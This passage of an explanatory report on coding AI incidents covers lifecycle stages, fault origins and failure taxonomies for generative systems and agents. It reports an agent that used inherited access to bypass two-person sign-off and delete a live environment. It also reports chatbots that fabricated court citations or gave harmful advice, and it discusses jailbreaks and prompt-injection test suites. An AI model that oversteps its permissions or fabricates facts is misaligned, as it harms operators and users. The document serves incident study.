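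Coding rules can also hide data faults that did reach the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* allows one primary failure mode per incident, so coders must choose between a data fault and anything that went wrong after it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* allows several, but its coders looked for the issues closest to the harm, and training data faults are usually among the furthest from it.

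Coders may instead be too quick to blame the data when a system visibly treats groups differently, because biased training data is the first explanation that comes to mind. In the AI Incident Database, coders marked "Distributional Bias" as known more often than as potential. "Limited Dataset", which is harder to recognise from a system's output, is among the most common potential causes but not the most common known ones.

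Evidence on data faults in generative systems is still thin. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, 86 of 499 incidents involved problematic collection or use of data and only 25 involved poor training data. That gap may reflect differences in publicity more than in frequency. Artists and writers can sue a company that trained on their work, and their lawsuits put the alleged fault on the public record. Someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot usually cannot tell whether it came from an error in the training data or the model made it up, so a coder will record "hallucination" in either case.

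## At which stage of the lifecycle did the failure enter?

A fault in data can remain in a system for years before the system hurts anybody. If coders can identify the stage at which the fault entered, such as design, training or operation, they also learn who could have prevented it and when. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) repeats a common claim about software, that each stage of delay makes an error ten times as expensive to fix. Operation comes four stages after concept in the paper's scheme, so an error made at the concept stage would be 10,000 times as expensive to fix in operation. That is hard to believe as a general rule, but early repairs are usually cheaper.

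### Four moments on one timeline

A stage code is ambiguous unless the codebook specifies which moment it describes. It could be when the fault was introduced, when conditions exposed it, when it caused harm or when it was detected. These moments can be years apart, as in this fuller version of the earlier example of a diagnostic model.

| Date | Event | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Developers train the model on scans from a single hospital | Introduction |
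| June 2024 | A second hospital, with a different make of scanner, starts using the model | Exposure |
| January 2025 | The model misses a tumour, and the patient's treatment starts months late | Harm |
| September 2026 | Doctors notice that most of the missed tumours came from the second hospital's scanner | Detection |

If a codebook refers only to "the stage of the failure", one coder could record training, another deployment and a third operation, and each could defend the choice. The MIT timing variable, for example, mostly ends up recording the moment of harm. Detection can also come before harm. If testers had tried the second scanner in 2023, they would have found the failure first, and there might have been no incident to code.

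Scott and Yampolskiy make part of this distinction by defining an error as a static condition that may lead to a failure, and a failure as an event. In the example, the error existed from March 2023, but the failure did not happen until January 2025. Reporters can usually date the harm and the detection, but the error is normally introduced inside a company, where nobody may have noticed it.

### From concept to decommissioning

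Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme has six stages: concept, design, development, testing, operation and decommissioning. The concept stage covers systems that perhaps nobody should have built. They apply this code to Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre, as its makers intended. Decommissioning covers problems caused by getting rid of a product, but none of their examples has this code.

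A failure can enter at more than one stage. Scott and Yampolskiy code the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, under design, development and operation. Only seven of their 43 sets of codes for reported failures contain more than one stage, though. Design appears 15 times, development 12, testing and operation nine each, and concept six.

Scott and Yampolskiy picked these examples as illustrations, so the counts are not evidence of how often faults enter at each stage. Even so, operation is the only stage in just four of their 43 sets, while the MIT tracker codes 98 per cent of incidents as post-deployment. Much of that difference is probably because Scott and Yampolskiy code the origin of the fault and the tracker codes the time of the harm.

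The scheme's main weakness is that it names the stages without defining their boundaries. Scott and Yampolskiy blame a lack of training data for face-recognition systems that could not detect black people, and code this as a design failure. They code a group of other biased systems, including the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, as development failures. They give no rule to explain the difference. They admit that their codes for preventability and human intention are partly subjective, but do not mention the same problem with stages.

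The "testing" label is particularly confusing. It is the only stage assigned to a bug that let iPhone users listen in on other people through FaceTime. Testers don't normally introduce such a bug, but they may fail to find it, so the label seems to record a missed chance to detect the fault. A codebook could record both facts with one field for where the fault entered and another for the check that should have caught it.

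### Following a fault through the pipeline

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) divides the work more finely and identifies seven sources of harm, which can occur together.

| Part of the work | Source of harm | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generating data | Historical bias | The data accurately reflect a world whose patterns are themselves harmful |
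| | Representation bias | The sample has too few examples of some of the people the model will serve |
| | Measurement bias | The recorded features or labels are poor stand-ins for what matters |
| Building the model | Aggregation bias | One model treats groups alike although the same data mean different things for them |
| | Learning bias | A modelling choice, such as making the model smaller, worsens its results for some cases |
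| | Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the model will serve |
| Using the model | Deployment bias | People use the model for a different problem from the one it was meant to solve |

They use two imagined projects to show why the source of a bias matters. A medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, adds records of women who had heart attacks, and gets better results. A colleague finds that a hiring model rates women as less suitable and also adds women to the data, but nothing changes. The hiring model learned from people's ratings of candidates, so the new records contained the same prejudice as the old ones.

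Suresh and Guttag express this by treating the pipeline as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* selects cases from the population. Two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn what the developers care about into recorded features and labels. The developers then fit a model *f* to those records and use an evaluation function *k* to score it. When the model meets a new case *x*, a function *h* combines its output with other information *z*, such as a judge's own view, to produce a decision *d*:

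d = h(f(x), z)

Adding more women to the data changes *s*. This helped with heart attacks, where the fault was in *s*, but not with hiring, where the fault was in *t*, the way the company measured suitability. An investigator with access to a system can test for the faulty function by changing one function at a time and checking whether the harm remains. Outsiders can rarely do this, but they can look for a case where the developers tried such a repair and reported the result.

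The framework also gives a more detailed account of COMPAS than a single code for development would. Suresh and Guttag find measurement bias in its data, which used arrests as a proxy for crime even though police watch minority communities more closely. They also point to deployment bias, which better data would not solve. Courts may use such tools, which are meant to predict future crimes, to help decide the length of a sentence.

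Evaluation bias raises the same difficulty as Scott and Yampolskiy's code for testing. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 per cent of the images in one common face benchmark and 4.4 per cent in another, so companies that used these benchmarks did not discover how badly their products performed on this group. A bad benchmark can also introduce faults, in the sense that developers across the field build models to score well on it, although these two did not cause the errors in any one product.

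Historical bias is harder to place because the developers carried out every step correctly, including sampling and measurement. Only the decision to use the data for that purpose is questionable, and Scott and Yampolskiy would probably assign it to the concept stage.

### Stage codes applied to real records

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit, collects evidence of failures in general-purpose AI. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* takes its six lifecycle stages from a standard process for data-mining projects: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. It has no later stages for operation, maintenance or retirement, so a fault introduced by an update two years after release would have no obvious place.

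*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* reproduces an AVID record about a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model gave biased ratings to the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]", with India and Iraq among the countries tried. The record puts this failure under deployment. The model almost certainly learned the bias in training, so the code reflects when someone noticed it, after the model's release.

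Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, coded a larger set of 202 reports. In September 2024 they downloaded 622 AIAAIC reports of events in 2023 and 2024, and selected the 210 that the repository labelled as privacy or ethical issues. They then removed duplicates and unsuitable reports and added a few new ones. Two researchers coded the reports independently in weekly batches, then met to settle disagreements and refine the codebook. One incident could have several codes.

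| Stage | Incidents | Share of 202 | What the stage includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 29 | 14% | Reuse of personal data to train models; bad training data |
| Deployment | 62 | 31% | Reuse of personal data to run AI features; false outputs; data breaches |
| Application | 124 | 61% | Deepfakes; stalking; harmful or unlawful uses |
| User communication | 10 | 5% | Public figures spreading misleading AI content; unclear terms of service |

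The researchers coded contributing causes separately. They found organisational causes, such as failing to obtain informed consent, in 117 incidents (58 per cent) and human causes, such as deliberate abuse, in 69 (34 per cent). Technical causes appeared in 25 (12 per cent), and 15 reports contained no information about the cause.

The researchers sorted incidents by the stage where the trouble occurred. This is useful for planning a response but doesn't show where the fault entered, so the 14 per cent for training is not an estimate of how many faults entered there. In 28 of the 29 training incidents, a company had reused people's data, so the wrong itself took place during training. The other incident concerned biased or false training content. When a chatbot falsely accused a journalist of crimes, apparently because the journalist had spent years covering trials, the researchers coded it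 under deployment as false behaviour, though the model may well have formed that association in training.

Hadan and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They describe incidents before deployment as a blind spot, because developers and the organisations that use AI each disclosed fewer than 5 per cent of the incidents, and they say that their data did not fully capture failures in testing and maintenance. Their sample is also limited, because 12 of the 20 reports they checked without the privacy or ethics label still met their definitions. They judged that these 12 showed similar patterns, but a check of 20 reports could easily miss a difference in the less common stages.

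### IBM's alternative to asking where a fault began

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier and had the advantage of seeing the code. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues at IBM (1992) objected to asking programmers where a defect had entered, because a programmer who has just fixed a bug has to speculate about the whole project to answer. They argued that the replies may make a good opinion survey but do not measure the process.

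Their method, known as ODC, replaces the speculation with two steps:

1. The programmer records what kind of repair the defect needed, choosing one of eight types: function, interface, checking, assignment, timing, build, documentation or algorithm.
2. A table, drawn up in advance, links each type to the stages of work that usually produce it.

A function defect, for example, affects a major capability and requires a formal design change. This suggests that it entered during high-level design, even if a tester finds it just before release. An assignment defect, such as a wrong starting value, involves only a few lines of code. Because the programmer has just made the repair, they can identify the defect's type much more easily than the stage at which it entered.

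ODC also lists a defect's trigger, meaning the circumstances that exposed it, separately from where and when the defect entered (Tian, 2005, *Software Quality Engineering*).

Chillarege and colleagues tried the method on a component with a difficult history. Near the end of its development, the number of defects almost doubled, and function defects, which should have been rare by then, rose to nearly half of the total. The pattern suggested that the team needed to review the design again, not simply test harder. This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the trouble, so it was an easier test than predicting trouble in a new project. They also warned that each organisation needs time to learn what a normal pattern looks like.

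Analysts of AI incidents should therefore look for evidence of the repair. They could use Suresh and Guttag's functions as repair types. If adding records from a missing group solves the problem, it probably entered in sampling. If the developer had to change the labels, it entered in measurement. But an AI developer can often hide a fault without removing it, for instance by blocking certain answers, and the type of repair is then weak evidence of the origin. Hadan and colleagues found five incidents in which the problem returned after developers tried to delete false information or correct a system's behaviour, so those repairs may not have reached the fault.

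Outsiders who don't know about the repair can try a counterfactual question. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, looked for incidents in which an AI system had the opposite trait from the one workers wanted, such as being imaginative instead of practical. Part of their test was whether the incident would still have happened if the system had had the trait workers preferred. The researchers had also surveyed 197 developers about the traits they would choose for the same tasks. They attributed a mismatch to developers if the developers preferred the trait that caused trouble, as was the case for 74 per cent of mismatches.

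That figure is weak evidence about the stage at which particular faults entered. The researchers recruited developers with AI expertise, not the people who built the systems in the news. The survey can show that developers tend to favour speed where workers want explanations, but a particular system may be fast and opaque because its buyer chose the cheapest version.

### Was Tempe a testing failure?

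Scott and Yampolskiy code the Tempe crash under a single stage, testing. They rely on a news article published in May 2018, long before the official investigation ended, and give the early explanation that the software dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm. Testing was a reasonable choice on that explanation, because engineers often adjust a system's sensitivity during trials and Uber seemed to have adjusted it too far.

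The later findings support other stages.

| Stage | What would have entered there | What evidence would support the code |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Rules that made no provision for jaywalkers, discarded an object's earlier positions and delayed braking | Requirements and hazard analyses that left out pedestrians away from crosswalks |
| Development | A mistake in turning a sound design into software | Requirements that covered such pedestrians, and code that did not follow them |
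| Testing | A decision to use public roads without first trying such a crossing, or after a failed trial | Plans and results from simulations and closed tracks |
| Operation | The change from two operators per car to one, with little review of the video | Rates of phone use and late reactions before and after the change |

There is a strong case that the failure entered at the design stage, because Uber suppressed braking for one second and switched off Volvo's own safety systems by choice, not through coding errors. The missing provision for jaywalkers could have been a development error, but only if an earlier requirement had called for one. Dated design documents and the software's change history would show whether such a requirement existed.

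The argument for placing the failure in the operation stage is based on a different fault, the removal of the second operator, who might have noticed the woman or told the first operator to put the phone away. Removing the second operator would matter much less if the records showed that operators used their phones just as often when they worked in pairs.

The software failure is best coded as design and the supervision failure as operation, with a note that the car was still under test. The road test exposed the software's braking rules but did not create them. A testing code can also be defended if "testing" means a period in the project's life, because the whole programme was a test, the operator was part of its safety procedure, and Uber introduced the weak supervision during that period. If the codebook allows only one stage, it should be design, because a second operator could only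 have compensated for the software's rules.

### When one firm's deployment is another's development

Most lifecycle schemes suit a single organisation that builds a product, releases it and eventually retires it. Chillarege and colleagues warned that different organisations sometimes carry out different stages, and that asking where a defect entered cannot work if the process keeps changing. In AI, it is now normal for stages to be split between organisations and for the process to keep changing.

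A stage code needs to include the organisation whose lifecycle it refers to, because the same failure can correctly be coded at different stages for different organisations. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software company fine-tunes it on medical text, and a hospital writes instructions for it and connects it to patient records. Each deployment starts the next organisation's development. If the hospital tells the model to keep its answers short and the model then leaves out a warning about a drug, this is a failure in operation for the laboratory and a failure in design for the hospital. Broader schemes, such as the four groups of stages in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, also need to include the organisation.

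AVID's biased film model, for example, is DistilBERT, a general language model, fine-tuned on film reviews. The bias could have come from DistilBERT's original training text or from the reviews, and AVID's "model development" stage would cover both. To tell which, a researcher could fine-tune a different base model on the same reviews. If the bias disappeared, DistilBERT would be the likelier source, and if it remained, the reviews would be.

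Such experiments can mislead when a failure depends on two conditions together. Suppose the hospital deletes its instruction about short answers and the drug warning comes back. The instruction may have been the fault, or it may only have exposed the model's existing tendency to drop warnings when it has little space. Removing either the instruction or the tendency would have prevented the omission, so a coder has to know what the hospital could reasonably expect of the model. The fault entered with the supplier if it promised in its documentation that the model would keep safety warnings in short answers, and with the hospital if the supplier advised against such instructions there.

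Retraining makes the labels "before deployment" and "after deployment" unreliable even within one company, since a model can acquire a new fault in its tenth update. The most useful evidence is a set of old versions. An investigator can run the input that triggered the failure on each version and find the first that gives the bad answer, much as programmers search a project's history for the change that broke it. The coder can then record that version and the kind of change, such as new training data, a revised instruction or an added tool. Outsiders can run this test on models they can download, if somebody has kept the earlier versions. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, they usually depend on the developer to run it.

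## How are failures of generative AI coded?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video. Outsiders can seldom rerun an old version of a commercial chatbot, so people who code its failures usually work from its output and what someone then did with it. The user's actions matter more with generative AI than with older systems. For example, someone can use a voice-cloning program that works perfectly to steal from a company.

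The codebook in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* covers both the system and the user. Its seven authors, all at Carnegie Mellon University, applied it by hand to 499 incidents.

### Fourteen failure modes

The researchers combined the records of AIID and AIAAIC and kept the incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor, which is largely automatic and defines incidents more broadly.

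They adapted the taxonomy by Raji and colleagues, deriving three finer codes from its "implementation failure": hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning and failure to comply with contextual norms. To find codes for failures in how people use a system, they borrowed Slattery and colleagues' questions about entity, intent and timing. They then added and revised categories as they read the incidents.

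| Group | Failure mode | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (112) | Problematic data collection and use | Developers gather or use data indiscriminately, for instance without consent | 86 |
| | Poor-quality training data | The data are biased, unbalanced or badly cleaned | 25 |
| | Resource demands | Training or running the system costs too much in materials or labour | 3 |
| Development and evaluation (118) | Hallucination | The system presents false or misleading claims as facts | 56 |
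| | Failure to comply with contextual norms | The output is not what a user would expect, such as gibberish | 36 |
| | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | Somebody words a request so that the system misbehaves | 19 |
| | Failure of safety guardrails | A safety feature fails or creates a new problem | 13 |
| | Failure of commonsense reasoning | The system makes an error of basic logic | 2 |
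| Release (9) | Unanticipated use | The developer did not foresee a plausible use | 6 |
| | Lack of transparency | The developer does not make the system's limits clear to users | 3 |
| Use (301) | Malicious use | A bad actor uses the system to harm others | 198 |
| | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | Somebody uses AI where others expect human work | 80 |
| | Improper use | Somebody uses AI for professional work and does not check the output properly | 23 |
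| | Contested use | Nobody can tell whether AI was involved | 7 |

Use-related failures appear in 60 per cent of the incidents, and malicious use alone in 40 per cent. The ranking of failures depends heavily on the type of output. Text systems account for 219 of the incidents, and hallucination is common among them. For every other type of output, malicious use is the most common failure. If the databases included more voice-cloning scams, hallucination would make up a smaller share of the total even if chatbots hallucinated just as often.

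Some codes are broader than they sound. A guardrail can fail by being too strict, as when a chatbot refuses to help an author write a story with child characters. Contested use may involve no AI, as when a teacher wrongly accuses a student of using a chatbot. Counting that case as a failure of generative AI would stretch the term, because the mistake is the teacher's.

### Several codes allowed, one usually given

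The coders could record every failure mode that applied, but they were looking for the ones closest to the harm and seem to have recorded only one for most incidents. The 14 counts add up to 557, or 1.12 codes per incident. If every incident got at least one code, at most 58 of the 499 got more than one.

Li and Bickersteth's *Existing Risks of Generative AI* includes a case where a second failure code would have helped. Two men in China used an app to turn high-definition photographs into videos of moving faces. They fed the videos to the tax administration's face-recognition system, issued fake invoices and stole 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. The only failure code is malicious use, but the fraud also depended on an identity check that accepted a doctored video as a live person, which Raji and colleagues would call a failure under adversarial attack. The identity check was not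 generative, which may explain the omission, but it is the part the tax administration could repair.

Under another rule, if nobody knew whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case when coding the incident. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and the coders assumed that this was the wrong decision. The assumption is meant to settle whether harm occurred, but it also affects how the cause is coded. If the dog was dying, the advice may have been sound, and there was perhaps no failure to code. The researchers do not report how many of the 499 incidents depended on such an assumption.

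Two of the researchers coded the incidents. They trained together on a random tenth, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement by discussion. Neither the preprint nor the published version reports how often they agreed before these discussions. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but it also produces a single code when the evidence supports two, and readers cannot tell which of the 557 codes were decided that way.

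*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which follows the same approach for incidents involving children, does report agreement before discussion. Two coders independently coded a random 150 of its 1,331 incidents. Their agreement on failure modes was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, researchers want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. Agreement on whether an incident needed a worst-case flag was lower, at 0.58 on Cohen's kappa. The two codebooks differ, so the Carnegie Mellon coders may have agreed more or less closely than this, but there is no reason to assume that they agreed easily.

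### The lawyer's invented cases

In Incident 615 in the AI Incident Database, Zachariah Crabill, a lawyer in Colorado Springs, filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The court denied the motion. Li and Bickersteth use it to demonstrate the coding:

1. The coders identify what went wrong. ChatGPT presented invented cases as real, which is hallucination. Crabill put them in a court filing without finding this out, which is improper use.
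2. They choose up to two harms. Here these are damage to reputation and harm to human rights and civil liberties.
3. They record who suffered, in this case Crabill and his client.

The researchers argue that such a harm needs both failures. Crabill's failure to check would have done no damage if ChatGPT had cited real cases, and he would have caught the invented ones if he had looked them up, so either the developer or the lawyer could have prevented the harm. A scheme that allowed only the failure closest to the harm would record improper use and omit the software's failure.

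This causal claim is safe for the court cases, because the filing shows what the software invented and what the lawyer failed to check. The researchers became more careful about the dataset as a whole. In the May 2025 preprint, they wrote that use-related issues "caused" most reported incidents, but in the published version they wrote that most incidents are "associated with" use-related failures and called their analysis "strictly correlative".

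Improper use depends on the task, not the person's qualifications, so in the court cases the coders applied it both to lawyers and to someone without a lawyer who asked ChatGPT for help. Even these cases could take a third code, lack of transparency. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she had not realised that ChatGPT could hallucinate. If that is true, the developer's failure to explain the system's limits also contributed. The coders found a lack of transparency in only three of the 499 incidents. Reporters can see a false citation but are less likely to investigate what the lawyer had read about the product.

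*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, a later paper by the same research group, illustrates the failure modes with 24 short scenarios. Three of them show how much the choice of failure mode depends on the details. A chatbot that invents a local law about fences illustrates hallucination. A legal-advice tool that cites invented precedents in a letter about a parking ticket illustrates lack of transparency, with hallucination as a plausible alternative. A lawyer who copies a chatbot's output into court filings without checking it illustrates improper use, whether or not the output is false.

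Eight experts tested these scenarios, with four judging each one. They first chose the failure modes they thought fitted, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed. At least three of the four agreed in 21 of the 24 scenarios. That figure overstates how reliably the categories can be applied, because the researchers had written the scenarios to fit them and the experts had just read the argument for the intended answer. After seeing the experts' first choices, the researchers moved two scenarios to other categories and listed alternative codes for four more. One expert could not see when a use of a general-purpose chatbot would count as "unanticipated". The researchers left out adversarial prompting because it overlapped with malicious use and guardrail failure.

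### Is malicious use a failure mechanism?

Malicious use counts as a failure mechanism if the term covers what users do as well as what systems do. When a fraudster clones an executive's voice to order a payment, the software has not malfunctioned. A coder who could record only malfunctions, as in GMF, would have to leave the field blank or invent a fault. Coding malicious use separately also helps in choosing a remedy. A more accurate voice model would make the fraud easier, so the remedy has to be something other than a better model, such as tools that detect synthetic audio or trace its origin.

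The argument against the malicious-use code is that "malicious" describes what somebody wanted, not how they achieved it. The definition includes disinformation, fraud, defamation, security threats and sexual images made without consent. One person may trick a well-protected chatbot into writing harmful software, in which case its developer needs better guardrails. Another may download an image model that has no guardrails to improve. In the cases of faked nude images where the researchers could identify the tool, its makers had built it on an open-source model, which the malicious-use code does not record.

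Incidents with the same mechanism can also differ in intent. In 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online and briefly pushed down the US stock market. The coders recorded this as malicious use. If somebody had made the picture as a joke and strangers had taken it seriously, the software and the effect on the market would have been the same, but that label would have been harder to justify. News reports often do not establish what a person intended. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the boundary between improper and malicious use was among those that coders agreed on least.

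The counts suggest that the malicious-use code tends to displace information about the system. Only 32 codes in the dataset record a failed guardrail or a successful adversarial prompt. Even if each of the 32 belonged to a different malicious-use incident, 166 of the 198 such incidents would have no code for a safeguard that failed or was bypassed. Many of the tools may have had no safeguards, but the dataset has no code for that either.

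The objection is stronger for any scheme that already has a field for intent. Coders could record malice there and use the mechanism field to record whether the abuser got around a safeguard, used a tool that had none, or used one built for abuse. They can also separate the abuser from the company that could have intervened. For an incident in which hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues instead identify who provided or deployed the system that caused the harm, so an outsider who attacks a system does not count as its deployer.

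### Newer counts

Later studies rank the failures differently, partly because they use different rules for selecting and coding incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, malicious use accounts for 17 per cent of incidents and hallucination for under 4 per cent. That dataset also includes non-generative AI, such as recommendation systems and robotaxis, and each incident has only one failure code.

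Its most common code, at 30 per cent, is "violation of contextual norms", which applies when a company or user puts AI into a setting where it breaks expectations about safety, age or consent. For example, Snap added a chatbot to an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The Carnegie Mellon code for unexpected output sounds similar but covers failures such as gibberish, so adding the two together would mix faulty output with poor decisions about where to release a product.

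The change of codebook probably also lowers the share of incidents coded as malicious use. Of 447 incidents in which AI sexualised or sexually exploited children, the coders put 138 under contextual norms, 100 under malicious use and 78 under failure to comply with regulations. The Carnegie Mellon definition of malicious use includes sexual images made without consent, so that definition would probably have covered more of these incidents.

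*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, all involving systems in production between 2019 and 2025. Unreliable outputs and biases were the most common failures, although the paper describes misuse as the most prevalent threat for generative AI. Its misuse category includes tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, which the Carnegie Mellon researchers count as a development failure. Engineers' own records show a different pattern. In *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), hallucination caused by irrelevant material in the model's input accounts for 8 per cent of 150 production incidents.

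### Which failures get reported

All the counts based on public databases depend on which failures somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. The effect on a comparison between two causes is simple to express:

recorded ratio = true ratio × (chance of recording an incident with the first cause ÷ chance of recording one with the second)

The Carnegie Mellon dataset contains 198 incidents of malicious use and 56 of hallucination, a ratio of about 3.5. If harmful incidents of malicious use were 3.5 times as likely to be recorded as harmful hallucinations, the two would actually be equally common. Nobody has measured this difference in recording, but a factor of 3.5 would not be extreme. A faked video of a politician is made for the public to see, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice at home may never learn that it was wrong.

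The researchers expect news coverage to over-represent sensational failures that the public easily understands, and Li and Bickersteth expect the same of failures that affect celebrities and other well-resourced people. Faults in data collection and guardrails are probably under-reported, because companies have little reason to publish problems found in their own testing. Employees and students who use AI against the rules try to hide it, so the 80 incidents of undisclosed or unwelcome use may be a tiny fraction of the total. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

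Reporting bias also affects which incidents appear within a single code. Nearly all the hallucinations that harmed people's civil liberties in this dataset involved false information in court. Opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to look up citations, and court decisions are often public, so invented cases are easy to find and code. The large share of court incidents therefore doesn't show that chatbots are worse at law than at medicine or tax.

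Mengesha and colleagues argue that harms are so under-reported that a database count is a reasonable lower bound for most of them. Such a count can show that hallucination was involved in at least 56 incidents, if the codes are right, but not that it causes a smaller share of the harm than malicious use.

Comparing datasets that share some of the same bias is a little safer. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analyzed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harms were not malicious. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute the difference between that result and their own to generative AI itself, which is plausible because someone who wants a convincing fake needs a system that can produce one. But the earlier team coded incidents with language models and used different categories, so some of the difference may come from the method.

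Confidential reporting would show more of what the news leaves out. Li and Bickersteth recommend it and point to a repository that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, was developing. If companies reported faults there that they would not publish, the recorded share of design and development failures would probably rise, even if those failures were no more frequent.

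## How are failures of AI agents coded?

An AI agent takes actions itself, usually in several steps and with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, whereas a person using a chatbot decides what to do with its answer. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally needed for changes to live systems. The agent set out to delete and recreate the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the outage as an example of authority that spread beyond its original purpose. Someone coding the incident could equally blame the decision to delete the environment, or a sign-off rule that one engineer's access could bypass.

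Agents make incidents harder to code. A fault may enter at the third action and do no visible damage until the fiftieth. Harm depends on the agent's permissions as well as its decisions, because a command to wipe a database does far more damage if the agent has access to the live database and not just a test one. When several models work together, one may pass its mistake to the next. The coder also has to find out what the person who delegated the task allowed, forbade or never thought about.

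### A registry with compulsory fields

*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) catalogues 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Its makers collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations, and merged the duplicates. They included a record only if they could retrieve a supporting page and quote the words that established the event. They excluded another 52 leads from the counts because they failed this test.

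In AIR, the fields for how an event happened are compulsory. When the sources do not establish an answer, the coder enters "unknown".

| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Disclosure class | An attack or attempt in the wild, a safety failure without an adversary, a responsibly disclosed vulnerability, or a research demonstration |
| Realised harm | Whether a real party suffered the consequence |
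| Causal role | Whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or the source only elicited a response |
| Autonomy | Assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, judged by the event and not by the product's marketing |
| Attack surface | One or more of 12 kinds of system, such as a coding agent or a browser agent |
| Vector | One of eight routes to the failure, such as misuse, or instructions that an attacker hid in material the agent read |
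| Guardrail | The controls that the source mentions |

GMF lets coders enter a probable cause as "potential", whereas AIR's rules exclude it. This keeps guesses out of AIR's counts but leaves a lot of information missing. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not show whether a control had held or failed. The field for what an agent's tools could access is "unknown" in every record, so AIR cannot show how often excessive permissions contributed to a failure.

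The disclosure class mattered most, because real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and safety failures but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall share of records with real harm, 38 per cent, therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind the makers found.

The mix also distorts comparisons between agents. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, 54 per cent of the records for fully autonomous agents involve real harm, against 8 per cent for assistants. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Without them, the shares are nearly equal, at 6 out of 7 for assistants and 30 out of 33 for autonomous agents, although seven records are too few for a firm conclusion.

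AIR is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. It contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, consists entirely of attacks, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete the wrong files when no one is attacking it.

One curator assigned or settled AIR's labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked every record. Because the second person was not coding independently, AIR rightly reports no agreement figure. It does mark the causal role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total. It also discloses that its makers work for a company that sells security products for agents.

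### Twelve breakdowns between people and agents

Wang and colleagues code what went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They searched the 17 June 2026 versions of the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database by product name, tag and title. They screened 950 records and kept 695 incidents, excluding the rest for reasons such as the system not being an agent or the harm coming only from a company's data practices.

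The codebook has 12 failure modes in three stages, adapted from older guidelines for human–AI interaction. An incident can have several modes. An agent's autonomy is low if the user takes part in each of its contributions, and high if the agent makes and acts on decisions while the user only delegates, approves or watches.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
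|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
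| | Boundary violation | The agent does more than users understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person does not work | 25 | 17 |
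| | No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or from what the user wants | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose extends to others | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed | 49 | 5 |

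The coders assigned 1,142 codes, an average of 1.64 per incident, compared with 1.12 in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots or voice assistants, which a stricter definition of "agent" would exclude.

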